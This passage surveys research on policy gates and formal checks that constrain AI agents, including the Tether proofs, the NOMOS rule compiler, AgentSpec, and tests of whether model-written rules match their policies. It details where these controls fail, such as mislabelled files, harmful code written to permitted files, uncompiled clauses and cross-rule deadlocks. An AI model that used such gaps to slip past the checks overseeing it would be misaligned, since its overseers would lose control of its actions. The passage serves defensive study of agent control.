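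A person or program has to supply the collision test with a description of a possible situation. FORGE's Datalog rules allow similar checks, though Palumbo and colleagues note that these checks are not always complete for recursive policies.

For rules about sequences of actions, developers may also want to know whether an agent can ever reach a forbidden state. Testing single cases cannot establish this, because an agent may take any number of actions. Ray's result about counters implies that no method can answer such questions for every rule set, but a proof for one rule set may still be possible.

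### Seven guarantees from 24 rules

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give such a proof for a policy that controls coding agents. Their system, also called Tether, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and observes its effects. It translates the effects into a sequence of abstract actions of 11 types, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and checks them against the policy. Tether makes the changes permanent if the policy allows all the actions, and otherwise discards them.

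Every file has a confidentiality label (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order) and a second label that records whether the file's content is trusted. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and then repeats the upload. Copying gives the report the inventory's label, so Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, although the two commands are identical.

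If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the action is denied, so conflicting rules never produce two verdicts. Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean and proved that, for every policy in it, the order of the rules does not affect the verdict, adding a permissive rule cannot undo another rule's denial, and a blocked action leaves all labels unchanged.

They then proved seven invariants, statements that remain true after any number of allowed actions, for a policy with 24 rules. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context, the text that the model can see. The context has a label T of its own, and reading a file r changes it to

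T ⊔ σ(r)

where σ(r) is the file's label and ⊔ picks the higher of two confidentiality labels. The proof that T never reaches Secret works by induction:

- At the start, T is at most Sensitive, by assumption.
- Only two types of action can raise T: reading a file and receiving data from the network. The policy denies both if the source is labelled Secret. When it allows one of them, T and σ(r) are therefore both at most Sensitive, and so is the higher of the two.
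- All other actions, and all blocked ones, leave T as it was.

T therefore stays at or below Sensitive, however long the agent runs. The full invariant also covers copies of secret files, which keep the label of the original. Under other invariants, secret data never leaves the local network, and an agent cannot gain administrator rights after it has seen sensitive or untrusted data.

A language model writes the proofs, and Lean checks them. If the model finds no proof, it looks for a sequence of allowed actions that leads to the forbidden state. Seven invariants are easier for people to review than 24 rules with long lists of exceptions.

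The theorem holds for any initial labels, including wrong ones. If someone labels a password file Public, every invariant still holds, and the agent may upload the passwords. The theorem also covers only abstract actions, so it applies to real commands only if they are translated correctly into those actions. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation but did not prove it correct.

They also replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 4.7% of the 1,590 harmless ones. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, blocked 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When Auto Mode also received the policy as text, it blocked 89.2% of the harmful runs and 3.5% of the harmless ones.

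The comparison includes only runs in which Tether could model every action. It excludes, for instance, runs in which an agent writes harmful code into a file it is allowed to edit, because this breaks no rule about the flow of data. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so Tether may do worse on new tasks. Of its 74 false blocks, 50 concerned changes to protected files that the task had not asked for, and 17 came from commands that read secret or sensitive files, such as a text search across the whole disk.

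## When a language model writes the rules

In Tether, a language model writes the proofs, but nobody has to trust the model, because Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step. Lean can check whether a proof establishes its theorem, but not whether a rule is the right one. If it could, a company could let a model write its whole rule bank and avoid the labour that made expert systems so expensive.

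### Trusting the product instead of its author

The post *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* appeared in 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. It begins by contrasting a mathematical proof with a chess move. Other people can verify a proof step by step, so they do not need to trust the mathematician who wrote it. A chess move comes with no such evidence, so anyone who takes advice on a move must either trust the adviser or play well enough to judge the move.

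Many outputs of a neural network, like the chess move, are hard to check directly. Examining the network itself or relying on the process that trained it is also hard. The post's author instead proposes that the network write a program people can understand, and that this program produce the outputs. Someone who has checked a chess program can then trust its moves without being able to judge them or having to trust the network that wrote the program.

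The author's other example is medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy and test it on many prompts, but they cannot try every input, and they do not understand the network's calculations. If the model instead writes an expert system with explicit rules, it might be possible to prove that the system will not recommend homeopathy for any input. The author thought GPT-4 could already write a decent medical expert system with a little guidance.

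Several commenters doubted that readable programs can do hard tasks. One argued that all known examples of intelligence are brains and neural networks, whose workings may be too messy for anyone to understand except in outline. The author replied that, in that case, attempts to understand the networks must fail too. Another commenter added that anyone who can fully explain a network that does a task already has an understandable program for it. Writing a new understandable program that works as well is therefore at most as hard as explaining the network, and may be much easier.

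Another objection was that a stack of improvised rules would break on unusual cases. The author had no example of a hard task on which an expert system does better than a small trained network, but thought the main problem with such systems had been the labour of building them. IBM's Watson took a large team four years to build, whereas many copies of a language model could do centuries' worth of programming in a weekend. The author also accepted that practical systems would probably need some opaque parts, such as a network that evaluates chess positions within a readable search program.

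The most important objection for rule banks was that people have no clear reason to trust a program written by a model if they do not know whether the model is safe. The author answered that people check the program, not the model, but conceded that this works in practice only if the model does not hide flaws that the checkers cannot detect. The argument therefore supports trust only in what the check covers.

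### What a checker needs

A program can check every step of a proof because the theorem and the laws of logic are fixed before the model starts. A solver can also check the ban on homeopathy if somebody supplies a list of homeopathic remedies, by searching for an input that leads to one of them. But if the list omits arnica pills, the check can pass even though a patient may still get them.

The proof also establishes nothing about the rest of the advice. Suppose the model writes this rule:

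bacterial infection AND penicillin allergy → prescribe amoxicillin

The rule is dangerous because amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, even though anyone can read the rule and it does not conflict with the ban on homeopathy. A doctor or someone with a textbook could find the mistake, but a solver could not find it from the rule alone, and neither could most patients. Checking a rule requires a standard that does not come from the model, such as a written policy, an expert or a record of correct decisions.

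A company's policy is a standard against which a reviewer can check a model's rules. The airline's sentence about basic economy flights existed before any model turned it into a rule, so a reviewer can compare the two by eye or with automated methods. When a model draws a rule from its own knowledge, the reviewer has no source sentence to compare it with.

*GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) describes a system that produces rules of this second kind. (GOFAI stands for "good old-fashioned AI", meaning systems built on explicit symbols and rules.) A program prompts a language model about a subject, builds a graph of concepts from the answers, and translates the graph into facts and relations in Prolog. The resulting expert systems ran and answered queries without errors. But a program full of false statements can also run without errors, so a human expert still has to check whether the rules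 are true, even though the expert no longer writes them.

Dávila Quintero, who calls this extraction "decompiling", gives a small example. Claude Sonnet 4 received descriptions of four messages and had to write rules for when to read a message and when to skip it:

| Decision | Length | Thread | Sender | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Short | New | Known to the reader | Home |
| Read | Short | New | Unknown | Work |
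| Skip | Long | New | Known to the reader | Home |
| Skip | Long | Follow-up | Unknown | Work |

Claude proposed reading short messages and skipping long ones, which fits all four examples in the table. But the rule "read a message only if it is short *and* starts a new thread" fits them too. The two rules give different results for a short follow-up, but the table contains none, so a solver cannot choose between them. More examples could settle the question, as could the person who reads the messages. Dávila Quintero leaves open what makes extracted rules correct independently of the model, and what to do when a model invents plausible but wrong ones.

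### Compiling a policy in four passes

NOMOS, the system by Yu and colleagues that produced the over-broad basic-economy rule, works from a written policy and treats everything the model writes as untrusted. It turns the policy into a gate in four passes:

1. **Parse.** A program splits the policy into clauses and notes the section each one comes from.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes rules for each clause. It does this five times, because its output varies.
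3. **Resolve.** A program checks every proposed rule for structural defects, repairs or rejects the defective ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five attempts support.
4. **Materialize.** A program writes the surviving rules to a file, each with its source sentence, and reports every repair and rejection.

The language model runs only in the second pass. Yu and colleagues used Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters that a company can run on its own computers.

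When the model writes a rule, it must pick the condition from a fixed list of predicates. People wrote 34 of them for airline, retail and telecom policies, each with a small program that checks whether it is true. The model can only express "block when this condition holds", and a program then works out whether the rule is a prohibition or a precondition. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules more freely, and some were reversed and blocked what the policy allowed. Yu and colleagues report that these reversals disappeared once the model had to choose from the list.

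People also prepare two tables. One lists the commands that can lift the block a predicate imposes, and the other lists the details of a command that the predicate needs, such as a reservation number. With these tables and the software's own list of commands, a program can find structural defects by comparing sets of names. This takes milliseconds and needs no solver. The results for the two customer-service policies were:

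| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Rules proposed in five attempts | 79 | 53 |
| The rule blocks the command that would lift the block | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for commands that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The condition needs a detail that the command does not have | 8 | 1 |
| No command in the software could ever lift the block | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all commands and cannot be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
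| **All structural defects** | **29 (37%)** | **7 (13%)** |
| Too few of the five attempts agreed | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicates merged | 42 | 45 |
| **Rules in the finished gate** | **10** | **5** |

Some repaired rules went on to the vote, so they appear twice in the table. The defective rules named real commands but could not work as written. The program rejected no rule for naming a nonexistent command.

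A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues had a frontier model compile the airline policy, and six of its 91 proposals needed a detail that the command did not have. Another rule required authentication before any of the airline's 14 commands, but the airline software has no command that authenticates anyone, so the rule would have blocked them all. The gate repeats most of the structural checks when it loads a file, and it removed the rule then.

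Yu and colleagues collected a second set of proposals and compiled it with and without the checks. Without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. With all the checks, every rule could function, but this was almost guaranteed because the test for a non-functioning rule covers the same defects as three of the checks. The result without checks is more informative, since it means most of the unchecked rules were useless or harmful.

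### The authentication deadlock

One of these defects would have shut down the whole retail service. The policy tells the agent to begin each conversation by authenticating the customer, which it does by finding the customer's user ID from an email address, or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocks *every* command while the customer is not authenticated. The two commands that look up a user ID are the only ones that can authenticate anybody, and the rule blocks them too:

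- When the conversation starts, the customer is not authenticated, so the gate blocks all commands.
- The agent tries to look up the customer's ID, and the gate blocks the lookup.
- The customer therefore remains unauthenticated, and the gate goes on blocking all commands.

This gate blocks every action, but a proof of compliance would not reveal the problem. The proof would be correct, because no agent behind the gate can change an order for an unauthenticated customer. A solver would not find a contradiction either, since a conversation in which the agent issues no commands obeys the rule.

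The structural check finds the deadlock by comparing two sets. Let T be the set of commands that the rule blocks, and E the set of commands that can lift the block. If the sets overlap, the program replaces T with

T \ E

which contains the commands in T that are not in E. In this case it removes the two lookups. The repaired rule blocks ten other commands until one of the lookups has succeeded, which is what the policy asks for. If the subtraction leaves no commands, the program rejects the rule.

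The check examines each rule separately, so it misses deadlocks between rules. Suppose one rule blocks command A until command B has run, and another blocks B until A has run. Neither rule blocks the command that would lift its own block, so both pass the check, but the agent can never run A or B. Yu and colleagues built such a pair from their own predicates, and the gate loaded it.

### A payment rule that passed every check

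Structural checks also cannot detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS turned this into a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the policy allows them. The predicate and the command both exist and fit together, so the rule passed every structural check. A fixed list of predicates does not prevent the model from attaching one to the wrong command.

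Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which an agent had worked without a gate. For each command, they counted how many calls the rules would have refused in runs that ended successfully. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The compiler had attached the same predicate to the command that resumes a customer's phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. Deleting the predicate from both commands would therefore have removed a correct restriction along with the wrong one.

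This test relies on the benchmark's scoring to determine which runs count as successful. A company without such a score would need people to judge its recordings. A successful run can still contain a call that broke the policy, so a single refusal is weak evidence against a rule. Yu and colleagues therefore flag a command only if the rules refuse at least 90% of its calls.

With this threshold, the replay misses rules that are wrong less often. In successful runs, the airline rules together refused 31 of 43 calls (72%) to the command that the basic-economy rule guards, so the replay did not flag it, although some of those refusals were wrong. The replay also cannot detect a clause that the compiler missed entirely, because a missing rule refuses no calls.

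### The effect on violations and completed tasks

Yu and colleagues counted violations using separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer, because a gate judged by its own rules would look almost perfect. Violations are given as a share of the state-changing commands the agent carried out. The last column gives the share of all runs that succeeded without breaking a checked clause.

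| Test | Gate | Violations | Successful runs | Tasks solved at every attempt | Successful runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma 4 | No | 66.3% | 39.2% | 20.0% | 32.4% |
| | Yes | 2.6% | 47.6% | 32.0% | 47.6% |
| Retail, Gemma 4 | No | 30.8% | 52.4% | 24.6% | 41.0% |
| | Yes | 6.9% | 50.2% | 22.8% | 47.8% |
| Airline, Llama 3.3 70B | No | 86.9% | 22.8% | 14.0% | 18.4% |
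| | Yes | 7.1% | 46.8% | 44.0% | 46.8% |

The agents attempted each airline task five times and each retail task four times. On the airline tasks, Gemma's gains are statistically significant for succeeding two, three or four times in a row, but not for succeeding once or on all five attempts. The Llama agent used the rules Gemma had compiled, unchanged, and all its gains are significant. A company could apparently replace the agent's model and keep the rule bank, at least for these two models.

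Part of the airline gain comes from agents doing less. With the gate, the Llama agent carried out only 28 commands that changed the database in 250 runs, yet 117 runs succeeded. At least 89 of the successful runs therefore changed nothing, which means the right outcome in many of these tasks is to leave the booking alone. A gate that blocks wrong changes helps a lot with such tasks.

On the retail tasks, the agent carried out almost as many commands with the gate (582) as without it (611). The benchmark counted 229 runs as successful with the gate and 239 without it, a difference within the range of chance. Some of these successful runs broke a checked clause, 11 with the gate and 52 without it.

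This improvement depends on how one reads a single sentence. Both policies require the agent to list the details of an action and get an explicit "yes" before it changes the database. Yu and colleagues read this as one "yes" per command, and most of the 52 runs broke the clause by making a second change after a single "yes". If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the share of successful retail runs without a violation was already 47.1% without the gate, and the gate adds almost nothing. The airline gains remain significant under both readings.

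The strict reading can also inconvenience customers. In one airline conversation, a customer confirmed a booking, but the command failed because of a data-format error. The gate blocked the agent's second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent could have asked for another "yes" but instead apologized and transferred the customer to a member of staff.

### Clauses that nobody encoded

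On the retail tasks, 40 violations got past the gate, and 21 of them involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One clause restricts which payment method can receive a refund, and the other forbids exchanging an item for the same item. Most of the remaining 19 violations involved the confirmation clause, mainly because the compiled rule did not cover the command that changes a customer's address.

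The hand-written rules originally lacked the same two clauses. Yu and colleagues noticed this only after they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review a sample of 160 commands and compared its judgements with the results from the hand-written rules. Before they added the clauses, the gate's violation rate on the retail tasks appeared to be 3.3% instead of 6.9%.

The reviewing model was not a reliable standard either. It disagreed with the hand-written rules on 77 commands when limited to the clauses those rules covered. The records showed that the model was wrong in 30 of these cases. For example, it marked bookings made 23 hours earlier as having missed a 24-hour cancellation deadline. Another 43 disagreements were about how to read the policy, mostly the confirmation clause. In three cases the hand-written rules missed a real violation, and one case remained unresolved.

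There may be more gaps, because the compiler proposed rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. If neither the compiled rules nor the hand-written ones cover a clause, the gate does not enforce it and the measured violation rate does not include it. The airline figure of 2.6% therefore means only that the agent rarely broke the 16 clauses that had been written as rules.

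In one comparison, rules written by a model did at least as well as rules written by people. Gemma succeeded in 42.8% of runs when the gate used the 16 hand-written airline rules, 47.6% when it used the ten rules Gemma had compiled, and 46.4% when it used the frontier model's rules. The difference between Gemma's rules and the hand-written ones is just large enough to be statistically significant, but the difference between Gemma's and the frontier model's is not. A higher success rate does not establish that the rules match the policy, since Gemma's set contained the same over-broad basic-economy rule as the hand-written set.

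### When the model also writes the predicates

In NOMOS, people write the programs that evaluate predicates, so the model can make mistakes only in choosing a predicate and attaching it to a command. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) tested having a model write the predicates as well. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a predicate, which is a short program, checks whether the recipient is a family member of the user. If not, the system asks the user to approve the transfer.

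Wang and colleagues first wrote rules by hand for agents that run code, robots that handle household objects, and self-driving cars in a simulator. They then had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write rules for the same three areas. They gave it three sample rules and, for code and robots, a tenth of the risky cases as examples. On the rest, its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and 95.56% of the risky robot tasks. For the cars, it had no example cases, and its rules prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios, compared with all eight for the hand-written rules.

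For the robots, Wang and colleagues also report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. But their detailed results give 95.56% as the share of risky tasks that the rules blocked, which is normally called recall. So it is unclear what the 70.96% measures, and the two figures do not show how often the rules blocked a harmless task.

Some of the rules o1 wrote were too narrow. Its rule for protecting important configuration files covered the files named in o1's examples but missed similar ones. It also failed to recognize that a kettle full of wine should not go on a hot stove. One traffic law limits the speed to 30 km/h in fog or rain, but o1's rule enforced the limit only in the fast lane.

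Other rules were too blunt. Given a safety guideline against pouring liquids in ways that lead to unsafe results, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, even watering a houseplant. Its collision-avoidance rule made the car stop abruptly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. The hand-written rule reacted at ten metres and adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

The guideline about pouring does not specify which results are unsafe, so the model had to supply that part itself. A rule can therefore have a source sentence and still contain a part that nobody can check against that sentence. Wang and colleagues recommend writing requirements more precisely, which requires people to make more of the decisions before the model starts.

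### Rules fitted to test runs

Recorded behaviour can also serve as the standard, but many rules may fit the same records, as with the four messages. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) had language models revise a rule about when a simulated self-driving car keeps to its lane. The original rule, which another program had derived from data, did not match the outcome in 27 of 198 simulated runs.

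For each disagreement, a program searched for the smallest change in conditions, such as speed or distance, that would reverse the outcome. A language model then used the original and changed conditions to propose a new version of the rule. Further checks tested whether the proposal contradicted existing rules and whether it agreed better with the recorded runs. If the proposal failed, the model had to try again.

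Gaaloul and colleagues tried eight model versions from five companies, and every one reduced the disagreements from 27 to zero. The revised rules still differed greatly from one another. Some models had added limits that nothing in the car's stated operating conditions supported. For example, a condition that a quantity be above 0 could become one that it be between 0 and 8.

Human experts rated each revision from 0 to 1. GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode scored 1.0 for the validity of its conditions and 0.9 for keeping its changes small, but only 0.5 for its explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.2 for validity and 0 for small changes, but 1.0 for its explanation. Eight revisions of one rule are weak evidence about which model is better, but they show that a clear explanation can accompany an unjustified rule.

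The perfect agreement with the data is weak evidence, because the models revised the rule to fit the same 198 runs that Gaaloul and colleagues then used to score it. The study's definition of a disagreement may also favour narrow rules. A run that does not meet a rule's conditions counts as inconclusive, so a model can remove a disagreement by making the rule apply to fewer runs. An extra limit may exclude conditions in which the car drives safely, even though it looks cautious. Gaaloul and colleagues therefore recommend checking every new or tightened limit against the stated operating conditions, which the model did not write.

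## Testing whether a rule says what was meant

Comparing each rule with the policy sentence it came from takes expertise, and a long document can produce more than a thousand rules. Yu and colleagues found a reversed rule by replaying recorded conversations, but a company with a new policy has no such recordings. Several research groups have therefore built tests that automate part of the comparison. Most of these tests use a solver, which can compare two formulas exactly but cannot compare a formula with the policy sentence.

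### Why a solver's verdict is not enough

Suppose a model translates the parental-leave rule with the comparison reversed:

full-time AND months employed < 12 → eligible for parental leave

The formula is well formed, and many cases satisfy it. The same is true of the correct version with "> 12", so a solver that checks whether the rule can be satisfied gives the same verdict on both. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of error "verdict-preserving unfaithfulness". It proves that a score based only on the solver's verdict can never detect the error, because two formulas with the same verdict get the same score.

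A test's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. On pairs with matching verdicts, the solver's verdict has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, no better than chance.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, found the same limit when they tested the safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Their system, VERIMED, translates the 64 requirements into formulas. They put an error into each requirement in turn, and none of the 64 altered sets contained a contradiction. One requirement calls for disconnection and an alarm if the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C, and even a version requiring the opposite did not contradict the other 63.

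VERIMED still detected 63 of the 64 errors, because it could compare each altered formula with the original one. If A is the formula under test and R is a correct reference, the two are equivalent when no case satisfies either of these:

A AND NOT R

R AND NOT A

A solver can check both. For the reversed leave rule, it would find a full-time employee with three months of service who is not eligible, a case that the correct rule allows and the reversed one excludes. But a company that already had a correct formula for every sentence would not need a model to translate its policy, so a practical test needs a substitute for R.

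### Translating there and back

Round-trip translation checks a formula against a second one written by the same model. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. A language model turns a rule into a formula. In a second call, without the original text, it turns the formula back into English, and in a third it turns that English into another formula. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model decides which of the three steps changed the meaning and repairs that step, for up to three rounds.

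| Rules | Model | Equivalent at first | After repair | After repair, with Claude locating the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | (same) |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | (same) |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

To check whether the test identifies correct formulas, one of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 captured the meaning of the law. So did 8 of the 11 that had failed, so most of the failures were false alarms. The other four formulas each had a minor fault, such as a wrong bound. A second, automatic comparison used a small model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. Across all the repair methods, it flagged a change in meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed and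 29% of those that failed. Neither comparison gives a firm error rate, because the first sample was small and the model used in the second is unreliable on legal text.

A more basic weakness of the test is that only the first step uses the text of the law. If that step drops a condition, the English version also lacks it, and the third step turns the English back into the same incomplete formula. The test misses such errors more reliably when the model is better at the last two steps.

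Round-trip checks performed poorly in tests with known errors. *FOL-Proof* applied a similar round trip, run by small language models, to formulas that each contained one deliberate error. The check rejected only 22% of these formulas on one benchmark and 16% on another. When Singh and colleagues tested a round trip on errors that left the solver's verdict unchanged, its AUROC was 0.578, where 0.5 is chance.

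Repair does not help with these errors, because it starts only when the two formulas differ and stops as soon as they agree. On the traffic rules, Claude attributed the difference to the second or third step in about three quarters of its diagnoses. Repairing one of those steps changes the comparison but not the stored rule.

Reviewers can still use a failed round trip to find difficult passages. In Amrollahi and colleagues' test, no repair method worked on 26 of the rules. These typically had nested conditions, exceptions or thresholds that depended on another quantity, or needed a predicate missing from the vocabulary. In some rules with exceptions, the English version restated the exception as a positive rule, and the third step then reversed its meaning.

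### Translating the same sentence several times

VERIMED also looks for sentences that a model translates in more than one way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translates each requirement five times, at a temperature high enough to produce variation, and a solver compares the translations. At least two of the five translations differed for 12 of the 64 dialysis requirements.

Two of the machine's requirements set limits for detecting air in the blood line, one for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the other for "200 to 400 mL/min". The text doesn't specify which limit applies at exactly 200 mL/min. Some translations included this value and others did not, and the solver returned it as a case where they disagreed. An engineer can answer a question about one concrete value without reading any formulas.

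In VERIMED, however, a language model rewrites the requirement until all five translations agree, and the user reviews the new wording only afterwards. All 12 requirements reached agreement this way. But the model has then chosen a limit for a flow of 200, and the agreement is no evidence that this limit is right for the machine.

Repetition also misses any mistake that the model makes every time. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) had a small, specially trained model translate each logic problem ten times, then grouped the equivalent translations. A translation from the largest group was correct in 25.9% of cases, hardly better than the 24.1% for one picked at random. For more than two thirds of the problems, all ten translations were wrong, so no vote could have selected a correct one.

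Disagreement among translations is a good reason to doubt them, even where agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In Singh and colleagues' main test, the amount of agreement among five translations separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.863. The two studies used different models and problems, but their results are compatible.

### Readings from a grammar

*FOL-Proof* gets its substitute for the reference formula without a language model. It uses the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-built description of English, to list the possible readings of a sentence. "Every student read a book", for example, can mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same book. A program turns each reading into a formula, and a solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If it is, the program certifies the formula. It rejects a formula only after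 a complete search of the readings it can handle, and otherwise gives no verdict.

On two sets of artificial reasoning problems and a set of 2,000 longer sentences, *FOL-Proof* rejected every formula with a deliberate error. For formulas that small language models had written, its verdicts matched the reference standard in 99.7% to 100% of cases.

That standard consists of the formulas supplied with the benchmarks, allowing for differences in how names are written, so it is narrower than "what the sentence means". To create the deliberate errors, a program made one change to a correct formula, and a solver confirmed that the result was no longer equivalent. The benchmarks use simple, regular English, and the researchers prepared separate interpretation rules to match the conventions of each benchmark's formulas. The figures therefore establish that the method reproduces these conventions,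 but they provide little evidence of how it would handle a company's refund policy. The logic also has no arithmetic, so it cannot compare a number of months with 12.

Even on this material, the program often gives no verdict. It certified 78% of the correct formulas in the benchmark ProofWriter and abstained on the rest. A reasoning system that used only certified formulas gave only correct answers, but one uncertified premise was enough to stop it from answering. It answered 26% to 70% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

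*FOL-Proof* wrongly accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P". In an airline's policy, this would turn "some fares are not refundable" into "no fare is refundable". The grammar generates this reading, but English speakers would rarely intend it. Someone must therefore still decide which of a sentence's possible meanings its author intended, even when all of them are listed.

Singh and colleagues found a similar gap with a learned test. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to predict, from only the problem text and a formula, whether the formula is equivalent to the reference, and it reached an AUROC of 0.961. For a set of disputed cases, a panel of language models also voted on what the text meant. On these cases, the trained model scored 0.907 against the reference formulas but 0.679 against the panel, while an ordinary language model acting as judge scored 0.654 against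 the reference formulas and 0.778 against the panel. Training had made the verifier better at predicting the reference, which on these cases differed from judging the intended meaning.

### Comparing each rule with its sentence

A test can also compare the finished rule with the original sentence and send doubtful cases to a person. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) does this for rules about who may read or change which data. It uses 714 sentences from the requirements for a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system.

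A language model fills in a fixed form for each source sentence, with fields for the person, the action, the data and any condition. A program then uses a template to write the rule as an English sentence. In a separate call, a language model checks whether the original sentence states the same rule. Unlike a round trip, this comparison includes the source text. Five simple checks that don't use a language model look for other signs of a misreading, such as a "must" in the original sentence when the form contains no duty.

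The researchers had marked 31 of the 714 results as wrong, with help from a language model and without knowing which system had produced each result. The check flagged 75 sentences (10.5%) for human review, including 26 of the 31 errors. Of the rest, 24 had minor problems and 25 were correct. If the reviewer fixes every error among the 75, the share of wrong results falls from 4.3% to 0.7%.

In 18 of the 31 errors, the model missed a permission or duty and recorded only that one thing contains another, for example that the system contains a list. The judge then had no rule to compare with the sentence. The check found 17 of these errors, mainly through two of its simple tests.

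Dropped conditions were much harder to catch. The model dropped a condition in four cases, and the check found only one. If a sentence lets students register until Friday, a judge can easily accept the rule "students may register" because its wording is close to the sentence's, even though the rule would let students register at any time.

The judge detected most of the errors that the researchers had inserted. It found 109 of 120 rules that gave access to too much data, such as a patient's whole record instead of the patient's identification number. An earlier set of structural tests had found only 11 of them. Across six kinds of inserted error, the judge found 94.6%. The real errors it missed were subtler than most of the inserted ones, so testing only with inserted errors would have made the check look better than it was.

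### When translators share mistakes

Repeated translation and ARc's three-model check both treat agreement as evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the translators tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three translators each get 5% of sentences wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125% of cases. Now suppose half of each translator's errors are common to all three, perhaps because the sentence is misleading. These common errors alone occur in 2.5% of cases. The chance that all three go wrong separately on another sentence adds almost nothing, so the total is about 2.5%, or 200 times as high as before. Ten translators with the same common errors would do no better.

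ARc's results look more like the second case. Requiring three matching translations cut the share of wrong answers that ARc approved from 4.8% to 1.8%. If the 4.8% had come entirely from independent translation errors, about 0.01% would have remained, and the test would probably have had no wrong approvals instead of ten. Shared misreadings could explain the remaining errors, but so could wrong rules, because all three translations go to the same unreviewed rule bank. The published figures do not separate the two causes.

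Other tasks provide clearer evidence that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if they come from the same developer or share an underlying design. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. Better translators should make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be common to all of them.

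Majority voting is less useful when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which model. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

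These figures do not transfer directly to formalization. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so two models can choose the same one by chance, but a sentence can be mistranslated in many more ways. The access-control study by Habib and colleagues is closer to formalization. They repeated their check with a judge from another model family. The first version missed 5 of the 31 errors and the second missed 7, including four that the first had also missed. If the misses were independent, the two versions would have shared about one. Some of this overlap comes from the five simple checks, which were the same in both versions.

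A company could measure how much its own translators' errors overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes all pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong and calculates the share in which both are wrong in the same way. For two translators that each err 5% of the time, this share is below 3% if their errors are independent and about a third if they share half their errors. Someone would first have to prepare sentences with known correct translations.

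In "N-version programming", which long predates language models, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote decides the output. Software engineers hoped that the versions' errors would be independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 versions of one program, all written from the same requirements and each run on a million test inputs. In a passage that Ganssle quotes, Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the one problem they had studied.

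*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual programs as extremely reliable, yet several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers had worked separately at two universities. We have less reason to expect independent errors from language models that learned from much of the same text than from those programmers.

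### What a few hours of human review achieved

People who know a policy can catch mistakes that all the models share. ARc gives them several ways to do this, including printing the rules in English from fixed templates and using a solver to generate example cases from the rules. For the reversed leave rule, the solver could produce a full-time employee with three months of service who counts as eligible. Someone in the personnel department would see that this is wrong without reading any logic. Because the solver derived the case directly from the rules, the mistake must be in the rules and not in the translation of a question.

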